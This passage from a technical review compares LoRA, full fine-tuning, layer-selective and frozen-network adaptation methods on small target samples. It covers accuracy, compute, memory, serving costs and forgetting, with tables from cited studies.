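| Decoder, written verdict | Preset | 78.7% | 81.3% | +2.65 points |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Preset | 82.7% | 82.6% | −0.08 points |
| Encoder, class scores | Tuned | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.37 points |

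At the preset learning rates, the full update led by two to three points unless the model also learned to write a reason. The lead disappeared when Alderete and colleagues tried six rates for each method on the encoder, using separate validation prompts. On those prompts, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its preset rate than at its best rate, while the full update scored only 0.2 points lower. The full update did well over a much wider range of rates, which helps a site with too few labels to tune the rate.

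LoRA's preset learning rate was too high here, whereas McGovern's was probably too low, although both were 0.0002. The same rate can have different effects partly because LoRA implementations multiply $BA$ by a scaling factor. This factor was 16 in Alderete and colleagues' set-up and, with the usual formula, would be 0.5 in O'Neill and colleagues'. A learning rate borrowed from another project is only useful together with its scaling factor and rank.

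Training the model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points, even though the reason came too late to change the verdict. A meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help. When labels are scarce, adding a short explanation to each one might help as much as a better update method, but this experiment used tens of thousands of examples, and a larger model wrote the reasons.

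### Fewer than 1,000 examples

Alderete and colleagues cite an earlier finding that LoRA scores 0.7 to 1.9 points lower than a full update on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. The figures come from *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which trained RoBERTa on 12 standard tasks with 10 or 20 random seeds each. On the smaller tasks in that study, LoRA scored higher than the full update. The table shows average scores. Prefix tuning trains a prompt for every layer of the model.

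| Training examples | Tasks | Full update | LoRA | Biases only | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 3 | 62.7 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Over 10,000 | 4 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

LoRA led by an average of 7.9 points on the three smallest tasks, but the lead comes from only two of them. On CB, a test of whether one statement follows from another, LoRA scored 82.1 and the full update 70.0. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects, LoRA scored 66.4 and the full update 54.7. Random guessing would score 50 on COPA, so the full update learned very little. On the third task, both methods scored exactly 63.46 in every run, which suggests that the models gave the same answer to every question.

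The full update's failure on COPA may reflect a poor learning rate or unlucky stopping points more than a general weakness. Results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation on CB of 13 points for the full update and 10 for LoRA. Prefix tuning did worse than the full update at every size, so training fewer parameters isn't enough to do well on small samples.

LoRA's deficit on the middle group also comes from only three of the five tasks. It trailed by about four points on each of two tasks where its scores varied widely between seeds, and by nearly two points on a third. It was slightly ahead on the other two.

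Some earlier reports that small updates match full ones came from faulty testing. Several studies used the same examples to decide when to stop training and to compute the final score. On a task with about 2,500 training examples, Chen and colleagues found that this raised LoRA's measured accuracy by 2.6 points and prefix tuning's by 9.4, but the full update's by only 0.3. The same mistake is tempting with a small target sample, because setting aside labels for validation leaves fewer for training.

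### Which layers to update

Updating only the right part of a network can give better accuracy than updating all of it. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) started with image networks trained on a large source dataset. They then trained one block of layers at a time, freezing the rest, on a much smaller set of labelled images from a new distribution.

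The best block to train depended on the kind of shift. With noisy or blurred photographs from CIFAR-10, training the first block gave 82.8% accuracy and a full update 79.9%. That test used 1,000 target images, but early layers were also a good choice with one image per class. When the same categories contained new kinds of objects, such as different vegetables, middle blocks did best. The last layer was best when the images stayed the same and the labels changed. In one artificial test that changed every label $y$ from 0 to 9 into $9 - y$, training only the last layer gave 93.8% accuracy, against 85.9% for the full update.

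Which layer of a network needs updating can depend on how the target data differ from the training data. Suppose a two-layer network computes $v^\top\phi(Bx)$, where $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and a new camera transforms every image from $x$ to $Ax$. If $A$ is invertible, changing the first layer from $B$ to $BA^{-1}$ undoes the transformation, and the last layer can stay as it is. If the first layer stays frozen, it may discard information in the new images that no last layer can recover. Suppose instead that every correct answer changes sign. Changing $v$ to $-v$ solves the problem, but changing only $B$ may not, because if all the numbers in $v$ are positive, the output can never be negative.

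Lee and colleagues also tested natural shifts in two datasets. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land use from different regions and years.

| What the update trains | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All weights | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| First layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
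| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

The Camelyon17 hospital images differ mainly in lighting, so training the first layer worked best on them. Training the last three blocks instead lost most of that benefit, though it gave the best result on FMoW. A hospital would therefore start with the early layers if it had a new scanner, and with the last layers if its diagnostic criteria were different.

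When the kind of shift isn't clear, the site has to test several options. Lee and colleagues chose the best block using held-out labels from the new distribution, which takes one training run per block. A small held-out sample is too imprecise for this choice. On Camelyon17, updating only the first layer beat updating all weights by 3.3 points, much less than the uncertainty in an accuracy measured on 50 images.

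Auto-RGN avoids the search by giving each set of weights its own learning rate, in proportion to

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert},$$

where $g$ is the gradient for those weights and $\theta$ the weights themselves. Layers with a large gradient for their size learn fastest. In a single training run, this did at least as well as an ordinary full update on all seven datasets in the comparison. The gains were between zero and 1.8 points, usually less than those from choosing the best block. A noisy gradient from a few labels could also point to the wrong layers.

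Layer choice matters more without labels. When Lee and colleagues adapted a network to damaged ImageNet photographs by entropy minimisation and kept the weight changes from one image to the next, updating all the weights reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%. Labels prevent most of this loss, so the case for freezing layers is weaker when they are available. In the labelled experiments, the advantage of updating only the first block also shrank as the number of labels grew, and all the accuracy gaps were smaller with a different optimiser.

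These results come from 2022 and fairly small image networks, but later tests also found that updating a poorly chosen part of a network can fail to help. Updating only the decoder usually hurt the speech recognisers described earlier. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) tested networks that approximate physics simulations, with 1,000 examples of new shapes. Training only the normalisation layers and the last layer, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training from scratch.

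In the same study, adding small convolutional modules with 5% as many parameters as the frozen network worked much better. Their error was 0.0412, compared with 0.0387 for the full update. When the physics changed further, this gap widened with one method of choosing training examples and narrowed with another. The comparison used a single draw of the data, so it is weak evidence that larger shifts always need larger updates.

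### When a full update distorts the features

Updating all weights can give better accuracy than training only a new last layer on data like the new site's, but worse accuracy on data from elsewhere. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten pairs of image datasets. On new images similar to the training data, the full update averaged 85% accuracy and the last layer alone 83%. On images from a different distribution, the averages were 59% and 66%.

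A network with two inputs and one feature shows the cause. It predicts $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, and the correct answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Pretraining has found the right feature, $b = (1, 1)$, and a new last layer starts at $v = 0$. Every labelled example has $x_2 = 0$. Training only the last layer gives $v = 2$, which is correct for every input.

A full update changes $v$ and $b_1$ together and stops when their product is 2. With small steps, it ends at $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.60$. The examples contain no information about $b_2$, so it stays at 1. The network is now right on all inputs like the training examples, but it predicts 1.25 instead of 2 for the input $(0, 1)$. The last-layer weight $v$ was fitted to the larger $b_1$ and is too small for the unchanged $b_2$. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because $v$ is smaller at every earlier step.

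Kumar and colleagues recommend training the last layer first and then updating all the weights. In the example, the first stage already gives $v = 2$, so the second stage changes nothing. On the real datasets, this sequence was 1 point more accurate than an ordinary full update on similar images and 10 points more accurate on different ones.

Distortion is a much smaller problem when the model already has a trained last layer for the task, as it usually does in test-time training. If $v$ starts at 1.8 in the example, the full update predicts 1.85 for the input $(0, 1)$, slightly better than the source model's 1.8. Distortion is a greater concern when a site adds a new class or attaches a new last layer to a general-purpose model. It also depends on good pretrained features and a large difference between the two distributions. When Kumar and colleagues tested on images very close to the training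 data, updating all weights gave better accuracy on both distributions than updating only the last layer.

Newer results on ARC support training the new part first. The new part there is a task embedding, which starts out untrained, like a new last layer. When Deliège and colleagues updated everything at once, the embedding often stayed close to its random starting value, and the rest of the network learned to work without it. Training the embedding first and the remaining weights afterwards improved the final score. In McGovern's experiment, however, this order did about as well as updating everything from the start.

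Full updates can generalise better than LoRA. In Alderete and colleagues' experiment, both methods trained a new last layer on the encoder. At the preset learning rates, the full update was also more accurate on prompts from other sources, scoring 69.6% against LoRA's 63.8% on artificial attempts to trick the classifier, and 82.4% against 79.1% on prompts from real users. These results don't contradict Kumar and colleagues, because LoRA changes the features too and its learning rate was too high. They show that freezing the original weights isn't enough to protect accuracy on other data.

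### Leaving the network frozen

Some methods use the labels without changing the network at all. Syed and Khan (2026), in *Rethinking Test-Time Training*, propose one for sites where even a small weight update might make the model unstable. The network turns each input into an embedding $z$, a vector of features. Their method applies a change of measure, which reweights the distribution of these embeddings,

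$$q(z) = w(z)\,p(z),$$

so that some regions count for more and others for less. The labelled examples determine the weighting, and the model makes its predictions under the new distribution. This needs neither gradient steps nor the source model's training data.

Another option is to fit a new classifier on top of the frozen features. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) does this with a language model that fills in blanks. It places each text in several templates, such as one that ends with "It was" and a blank, and uses the model's internal features at the blank. It then fits simple classifiers with exact formulas. One of these, ridge regression, has the solution

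$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the features of the labelled examples, $Y$ holds their labels, and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. A formula has no learning rate or stopping point, which removes two of the settings that are hardest to choose with few labels. Choosing $\lambda$ and the type of classifier still requires labels. The method makes this choice with five-fold cross-validation on the training examples and a separate development set, then fits the final classifiers on all the training examples.

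A classifier trained on top of a frozen network can separate two diagnoses only if the network's features already differ between them. Training only the classifier is therefore promising when a hospital defines the boundary between diagnoses differently, but much less so when a new scanner hides the details that the features depend on. In the second case, the update has to include the layers that extract features from the image.

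## What does updating all weights cost?

LoRA and a full update often reach similar accuracy, so the choice between them can depend on the resources and time they require. Both need arithmetic and memory for training, storage for the new weights, computing to serve predictions, and time before the updated model is ready. LoRA reduces some of these requirements much more than others. In the example below, it cuts the training arithmetic by a third, the training memory by seven-eighths and the storage by more than 99%.

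### Arithmetic

A language model uses each of its weights about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. A prediction with $N$ weights therefore takes about $2N$ operations per token. Training on a token starts with the same $2N$ operations. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, sets out what gradient descent adds. For a layer that computes $Y = WX$, it needs two more products:

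$$\nabla X = W^\top \nabla Y, \qquad \nabla W = \nabla Y\,X^\top.$$

The product $\nabla X$ carries the error back to the layer below, and $\nabla W$ is the gradient for the layer's own weights. Computing each one takes as many operations as the prediction did, so a full training step takes about $6N$ operations per token.

LoRA skips $\nabla W$ for the frozen weights but must still compute $\nabla X$, because the error has to pass through the frozen layers to reach the trainable matrices in earlier layers. That leaves $4N$ operations per token, plus about six for each trainable parameter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, skipping $\nabla W$ saves 33.6 million operations per token, and the trainable matrices add 0.8 million. The saving would disappear only at a rank of about 680.

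Over a whole training step, LoRA takes less compute than a full update, because the gradients it skips save far more than its small matrices add. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states that LoRA adds operations in training, contrary to popular belief, but this is true of the forward pass and not of the whole step. Hugging Face's training guide cites an estimate from Thinking Machines that LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of a full update, which agrees with the count here.

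Suppose a site updates a model with 8 billion weights on 100 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them five times, for a total of 250,000 tokens. The figures below are estimates, and those for LoRA assume rank 16 on every layer.

| | Full update | LoRA, 42 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Equivalent number of 500-token predictions | 1,500 | 1,000 |
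| Memory for weights, gradients and optimiser | 128 GB | 17 GB |
| Storage for 1,000 sites | 16 TB | 84 GB, plus 16 GB for the shared model |

Whatever the size of the model, training on one example takes as much computation as three predictions with a full update, or two with LoRA. Five passes over 100 examples therefore take as much as 1,500 predictions with a full update, or 1,000 with LoRA. Roughly the same ratios hold for image networks. A laboratory that goes through 50 cell images ten times with a full update does about as much arithmetic as it would to classify 1,500 cells.

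Training only the last layer takes far less compute. The frozen layers produce the same features on every pass, so the site can calculate them once and reuse them. In the example, this takes about as much compute as 100 predictions. The site can't reuse the features if each pass uses new transformed copies of the examples.

The count leaves out the comparisons that attention makes between tokens. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, these add less than 1% to the operations of a full update for an input of 500 tokens, but about a third for 20,000. LoRA needs just as many operations for these comparisons, so at 20,000 tokens it needs about 75% of the operations of a full update instead of 67%.

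### Spreading the cost over predictions

If an update costs as much as $U$ predictions and the site makes $Q$ predictions before the next update, the average cost of a prediction rises from 1 to

$$1 + \frac{U}{Q}.$$

With 100,000 predictions between updates, the full update in the example adds 1.5% to the compute used for predictions, and LoRA adds 1%. With 1,000 predictions, they add 150% and 100%. If the site updates the model for a single prediction and then resets it, that prediction takes about 1,500 times as much compute as usual, or 1,000 times with LoRA.

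Akyürek and colleagues' experiments cover both ends of this range. On BIG-Bench Hard, they trained for 40 steps with five sequences each, or 200 sequences in total. With LoRA, this takes about as much arithmetic as 400 predictions. Most tasks had 240 test questions, so the update added the equivalent of fewer than two predictions per question. An ARC puzzle used up to 500 training sequences, equivalent to about 1,000 predictions, for very few test grids.

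An update can also save arithmetic if it replaces examples in the model's input. In the worked case, rereading the 100 examples (50,000 tokens) for every question would take more arithmetic than a full update within 15 questions. A server can store the results of reading them once, but every new token still has to attend to all 50,000. By the same count, each prediction then takes about 2.6 times as much arithmetic as one without the examples, so a full update saves arithmetic overall after about 800 predictions and LoRA after about 500. This comparison assumes that the updated model does as well without the examples in its input, whereas Akyürek and colleagues kept them there.

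Operation counts predict running time poorly when a model writes long answers. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain in *InfiniLoRA* that a language model reads a prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time, and that writing speed depends mainly on how fast the processor can fetch data from memory. Training also processes whole sequences in parallel, so an update that needs as many operations as 1,500 predictions may take much less time than writing 1,500 answers one after another.

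### Memory for training

Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps running averages of the gradient and its square for every weight it trains. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses a common convention of 16 bytes per trained weight. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and the two averages take 4 each. A frozen weight needs only its own 2 bytes.

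A full update of the model with 8 billion weights therefore needs 128 GB. LoRA needs 16 GB for the frozen model and about 0.7 GB for its 42 million trainable parameters. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives similar proportions for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with 1,120 GB for a full update and 142 GB for LoRA.

These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores until it calculates the gradients. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured peak memory use of 188 GB during a full update of Llama 3.1 8B, about 60 GB above the estimate. Activation memory grows with the number and length of the examples processed at once, so smaller batches reduce it.

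The gap between the methods also depends on the optimiser. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues store Adam's averages in 8 bits each and the weights in about 24, which reduces total memory from 16 bytes per weight to 7. Measured peak memory fell to 121 GB, with no measurable loss of quality or speed. Unlike the standard version, this fits on a single NVIDIA H200 processor, which has 141 GB of memory.

Another variant discards each gradient as soon as the optimiser has used it. It needs only 5 bytes per weight, or 40 GB for this model, but it can't add up gradients over several small batches. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out that savings like these can make a full update possible on hardware that previously had enough memory only for a parameter-efficient one.

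LoRA's memory use can also be reduced, because nearly all of its 17 GB holds the frozen model. Storing each of the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink them from 16 GB to 4 GB. According to He and colleagues, this kind of compression allows LoRA training of models with about 32 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card.

### Measured training times

In practice, LoRA often doesn't save the third of training time that the operation count suggests. O'Neill and colleagues timed three Qwen models on eight H200 processors, with four datasets and four batch sizes. At matched settings, LoRA and the full update took almost the same time per step, even though the full update did about 1.5 times as much useful arithmetic.

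The processors in these tests ran at only a small fraction of their peak speed, from a few per cent to the low teens. One reason is that O'Neill and colleagues split every model, even one with only 0.6 billion parameters, across all eight processors. A better layout for the small models would raise utilisation and might change the comparison.

Zhu and colleagues explain why LoRA runs slowly for the amount of arithmetic it does. Multiplying the inputs by a thin matrix takes few operations, but the processor still has to fetch all the inputs from memory. For a batch of $m$ tokens, a layer of width $n$ and rank $r$, the number of operations per byte fetched or stored is about

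$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}.$$

At rank 16, this ratio of arithmetic operations to bytes moved is just under 16, while an H100 needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy. LoRA's other small steps, such as adding its output to that of the frozen layer, also move a lot of data for little arithmetic. In total, memory traffic was 2.64 times that of a frozen layer. Throughput fell by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass, with little difference between ranks 16 and 32.

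These slowdowns roughly account for O'Neill and colleagues' result. If a frozen layer takes one unit of time forward and one unit backward, a LoRA layer takes $1/0.60 + 1/0.64 = 3.2$ units. A full update takes about three, one forward and two backward. Zhu and colleagues also wrote code that combines LoRA's small steps and runs its layers 1.27 times as fast on average. That would reduce the 3.2 units to about 2.5, recovering some of the missing speed.

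Ko found LoRA slower than a full update for every combination of model and input length in his timing test. He ran the test on an A100 processor, with four examples at a time. Each time in the table is the sum of his forward and backward times.

| Model | Tokens per example | Full update | LoRA | Extra time with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, 345 million | 512 | 64 ms | 93 ms | 47% |
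| GPT-2 medium, 345 million | 1,024 | 107 ms | 139 ms | 30% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 512 | 104 ms | 142 ms | 36% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 1,024 | 205 ms | 229 ms | 11% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 512 | 177 ms | 222 ms | 26% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 1,024 | 343 ms | 437 ms | 28% |

The table somewhat exaggerates LoRA's disadvantage because it omits the optimiser's work. After each backward pass, Adam updates every trainable weight, and a full update has far more of them. The models are also small, and Ko expects LoRA to save time only when a model is large enough that skipping gradients saves more time than LoRA's extra steps add. He and colleagues add that LoRA helps most when training runs on several machines, because they have fewer gradients and optimiser values to exchange.

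The number of passes through the data can matter more than the time per pass. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on grid puzzles similar to ARC, searched for good settings, and compared the best run of each method. The table follows the paper in counting one H200 hour as two H100 hours.

| Model | Update | Passes | Minutes per pass | GPU hours | Accuracy |
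|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder (Qwen3) | Full | 20 | 53 | 70 | 53.9% |
| Decoder (Qwen3) | LoRA | 25 | 53 | 89 | 54.4% |
| Mixture of experts (Qwen1.5) | Full | 5 | 372 | 62 | 32.6% |
| Mixture of experts (Qwen1.5) | LoRA | 5 | 319 | 53 | 32.9% |
| Encoder and decoder (T5Gemma) | Full | 30 | 14 | 28 | 21.1% |
| Encoder and decoder (T5Gemma) | LoRA | 10 | 27 | 18 | 10.8% |

On the decoder-only model, LoRA used 27% more compute than the full update because its best run made 25 passes instead of 20, and each pass took almost exactly as long. On the encoder-decoder model, LoRA's lower total compute is misleading, since each pass took nearly twice as long and accuracy was only half as high. LoRA clearly saved compute at equal accuracy only on the mixture-of-experts model, where it trained just the attention layers. Each row is a single run, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

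### When memory sets the speed

LoRA can be much faster than a full update when memory is scarce. In *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*, Gravereaux and Islam (2025) trained TinyLlama on 1,000 examples using a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

| Update | Training time | File size |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 59 minutes | 48 MB |
| LoRA, rank 96 | 61 minutes | 289 MB |
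| LoRA, rank 256 | 73 minutes | 770 MB |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 145 minutes | 1,540 MB |
| LoRA, rank 896 | 364 minutes | 2,695 MB |
| All weights | 384 minutes | 4,196 MB |

The operation count can't explain a sixfold difference in time. Gravereaux and Islam used different settings to fit each update into memory. They report that the updates at the three lowest ranks processed eight examples at a time, although their description of the method gives a batch size of one. The update at rank 896 processed two examples at a time, and the full update processed one. Both used checkpointing, which discards activations and recalculates them during the backward pass.

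Gravereaux and Islam write that checkpointing doubles the computation, but the operation count rises by at most one forward pass, from $6N$ to $8N$ for a full update and from $4N$ to $6N$ for LoRA. The rest of the slowdown probably comes from the small batches and the lack of memory. Even at 2 bytes per number, TinyLlama's weights, gradients and Adam averages take up 8.8 GB, which is more than the card holds, so some of the data may have spilled into the computer's slower main memory.

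The study therefore supports using LoRA on a graphics card with little memory. It doesn't show that LoRA would be six times as fast on a card with enough memory for both methods.

### Few trainable weights can still need a lot of memory

Training fewer parameters reduces the memory needed for gradients and the optimiser's running averages, but the memory needed for activations depends on where those parameters are in the network. Training a parameter near the input means backpropagating the error through every layer above it and storing the activations this requires.

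Test-time prompt tuning is an extreme case, since it trains only 2,048 parameters in CLIP, in four vectors at the start of the text prompt. Each class has its own prompt, so for ImageNet the error passes back through the entire text encoder for 1,000 prompts. *LoRA-TTT* (Kojima, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead added LoRA to the last two of the 12 layers in CLIP's image encoder. It computed the text embeddings for the classes in advance, so the update didn't need the text encoder. It trained about 200,000 parameters, nearly 100 times as many as prompt tuning, but used less memory and time.

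Both methods updated the model on one unlabelled image at a time, but the memory comparison should also hold for labelled examples, because the error follows the same path through the network. The number of classes matters more than whether the images are labelled. A laboratory with six cell types would have only six prompts to process, so prompt tuning would need much less memory there than on ImageNet.

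Freezing the lower layers also saves time, because the backward pass can stop early. Ko tested this on Llama 2 7B with PaCA, which trains selected columns of the existing weight matrices and adds no new ones. LoRA took 7 hours 17 minutes, and PaCA on all layers took 6 hours 4 minutes. Restricting PaCA to the upper three-quarters of the layers cut this to 5 hours 16 minutes, with an average score of 52.0% on a broad knowledge test, against 52.2% for LoRA. With only the upper half, training took 4 hours 19 minutes, but the score fell to 47.1%, close to the 45.9% the model scored without any update. Freezing the early layers could reduce accuracy much more when adapting to a new camera or microscope, because those layers may be the ones that need to change.

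### Small devices

The memory needed for activations is the main obstacle to updating weights on small devices. In *TinyTTA*, Jia, Kwon and colleagues (2024) measured memory use while updating ResNet50, a standard image network, without labels. Training only the normalisation layers updated less than 10 KB of weights but needed about as much memory as training the whole network. Activations took up most of the memory in both cases, and most of them came from the early layers.

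A microcontroller, the kind of chip found in sensors and household appliances, may have only 512 KB of working memory. Tent exceeded that limit even with a network designed for microcontrollers. Jia and colleagues divided the network into blocks and attached a small classifier to each. Processing of an image stops at the first classifier that is confident enough. The update changes only these classifiers, so the blocks need no stored activations. This reduced memory use by up to a factor of six, and it was the only method they tested that could run an update within 512 KB.

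The developer has to train the extra classifiers on the source data before installing the model, so a site can't use this approach on a pretrained network that lacks them. A labelled update of the small classifiers should need similar memory, since the loss function adds almost nothing, but the device would also need some way to receive labels.

### Storing and serving a model for each site

After a full update, every site has its own copy of the model. With LoRA, sites can share one copy and store only a small adapter each. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) expresses the total for $n$ sites as

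$$S_{\text{model}} + n\,S_{\text{adapter}}.$$

At 2 bytes per weight, this takes up about 100 GB for 1,000 sites in the worked case, compared with 16 TB for full copies.

A site with its own server can add the product $BA$ to the frozen weights once, after training. Predictions then take the same amount of compute as before the update. A server that handles many sites has to keep the adapters separate. It multiplies the inputs from all sites by the shared weights in one batch, then adds the correction from each site's adapter. Thinking Machines notes that common software for running language models already supports this.

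Suppose the server has a processor with 96 GB of memory and reserves 16 GB for requests. It can hold five full copies of the model, or one copy and about 760 adapters. Sharing one copy also makes better use of the processor, because Chen and colleagues point out that it must generate answers to tens or hundreds of requests at once to run at full speed. If each hospital sends only an occasional request, a private copy will rarely have that many, but a shared one might.

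Adapters take up much more room in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. Every block, or expert, needs its own pair of LoRA matrices. Chen and colleagues give these sizes at rank 64:

| Model | Size of model | Size of one adapter | Adapters in 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 95 |
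| Mixtral 8x7B, 8 experts | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3 30B, 128 experts | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

The figure for Llama 3 8B matches adapters on the MLP layers alone. Rank-64 adapters on every layer would take about 0.34 GB.

Delays become severe when the adapters in demand don't fit in memory. Chen and colleagues tested Mixtral with 256 adapters on eight processors and aimed to start 95% of answers within a quarter of a second. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds. Their system, InfiniLoRA, moves the adapters to a separate server shared by all copies of the model. It handled up to about three times as many requests within the time limits.

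Smaller adapters are another solution. *Scute* (2026) describes a system for serving adapters made with methods such as VeRA, in which all users share one pair of matrices and each user trains only a few vectors. One RTX A6000 graphics card served 1,024 users this way. It sustained 1.5 times the request rate it managed with the same adapters converted to LoRA form, while still starting answers within a second.

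Loading an adapter takes time even when there is room for it. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) analysed records from a commercial image-generation service, where loading an adapter took 4.4 seconds on average. Requests ran for 39.2 seconds with an adapter and 23.6 seconds without one. Users who choose an adapter may also ask for more demanding images, which could explain part of the difference.

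### Delay before the new model is ready

Training for the full update in the worked case would take about two minutes at 10% of one H200's peak speed. O'Neill and colleagues found that starting the software and running a final evaluation added about 30% to the training time. With 100 examples instead of their 5,000, these fixed delays could easily exceed the training time, and LoRA does little to shorten them.

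Searching for good settings can take longer than either. Each setting requires another run, so trying six learning rates with LoRA takes as much computation as 6,000 predictions in the worked case, or four times as much as a single full update. In Alderete and colleagues' experiment, the full update was much less sensitive to the learning rate than LoRA. A site that can use a default rate for the full update but has to search for LoRA's would lose LoRA's saving in computation but keep its savings in memory and storage.

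If a central office trains the model and sends it to the sites, file size also matters. Over a 100 Mbit/s connection, a full 16 GB copy takes about 21 minutes to transfer, while an 84 MB adapter takes about 7 seconds.

A central office can also train many adapters at once on the same frozen model. Zhu and colleagues' system, which does this, trained 1.47 times as fast on average as a standard one, partly because of the improved LoRA code. *PLoRA* (2025) reports that the speed of the LoRA calculations rose almost in proportion to the number of adapters, from 2 to 32. This applies only to the small matrices, so a complete training run would speed up less. Full updates can't share work in this way, because each site's model has different weights after the first step.

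## What else can the update damage?

An update that raises accuracy at a new site can make the model worse at other tasks. The training loss covers only the target sample, so it does not penalize losing other abilities. Losing them may not matter to a blood laboratory, but a language model usually still has to follow instructions, answer general questions and refuse harmful requests.

### Measuring forgetting

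Researchers usually test for damage by scoring the model on old tasks before and after the update. A change in average accuracy can understate the damage, because newly correct answers cancel newly wrong ones. If 8% of answers go from right to wrong and another 8% go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the two versions of the model question by question.

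Guessing complicates the count. Suppose a model knows the answers to 73% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives it a score of 80%. If it guesses afresh in the second test, about 5% of all answers will go from right to wrong even though it has forgotten nothing. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect,

$$\frac{(1-a_0)(1-a_1)}{k-1},$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the accuracies before and after, and $k$ is the number of options. In this example it comes to only 1.3%. The formula treats the questions the model guesses before the update as unrelated to those it gets wrong afterwards, so it corrects too little when the same questions stay hard.

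*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) found a similar hidden loss in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of previously solved problems that the model now got wrong kept rising.

### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA often forgets less than a full update, but there are clear exceptions. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on large sets of programming or mathematics questions. They measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, where guessing would score about 33% on average. After training on programming, the model scored 41.4% with a full update and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64.

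At that rank, LoRA also learned less programming. At rank 256, it matched the full update's programming score and still forgot less. In mathematics, the two methods forgot nearly the same amount, and the full update balanced learning and forgetting slightly better. Forgetting generally increased with LoRA's rank and with longer training.

Equal accuracy on the new task can hide different changes to the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, broke each weight matrix into a sum of simple terms:

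$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term responds to one pattern in the input, $v_i$, and produces one pattern in the output, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Full updates slightly adjusted the strongest existing terms, whereas LoRA added strong new terms whose directions were almost perpendicular to all the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new terms intruder dimensions.

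They then shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to see whether it caused forgetting. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original terms of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause much of LoRA's forgetting and that weakening them barely affects accuracy on the new task.

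LoRA still forgot less than the full update in most of these experiments, but it forgot more at high learning rates. When RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task, every round added more intruders, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full updates. A site that updates its model every month should therefore avoid merging successive adapters into the same weights.

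*MemSFT* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports heavy forgetting after Qwen3-8B was trained on 500,000 biology examples, both with a full update and with LoRA. The model's average on five general tests fell from 80.6 to 67.0 after the full update and to 63.5 after LoRA, although LoRA had learned less biology. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) also reports one setting in which a full update kept more accuracy on other tasks, but warns against drawing a general ranking from it.

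These training sets are far larger than a typical target sample. Harmon and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models forgot little after a small amount of further training, but that training taught reasoning rather than adapting the models to a new site.

*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with four-shot training on image classes whose definitions had changed. Its low-rank update acts mainly on images affected by the new definitions.

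| Version of the method | Accuracy where definitions changed | Accuracy elsewhere |
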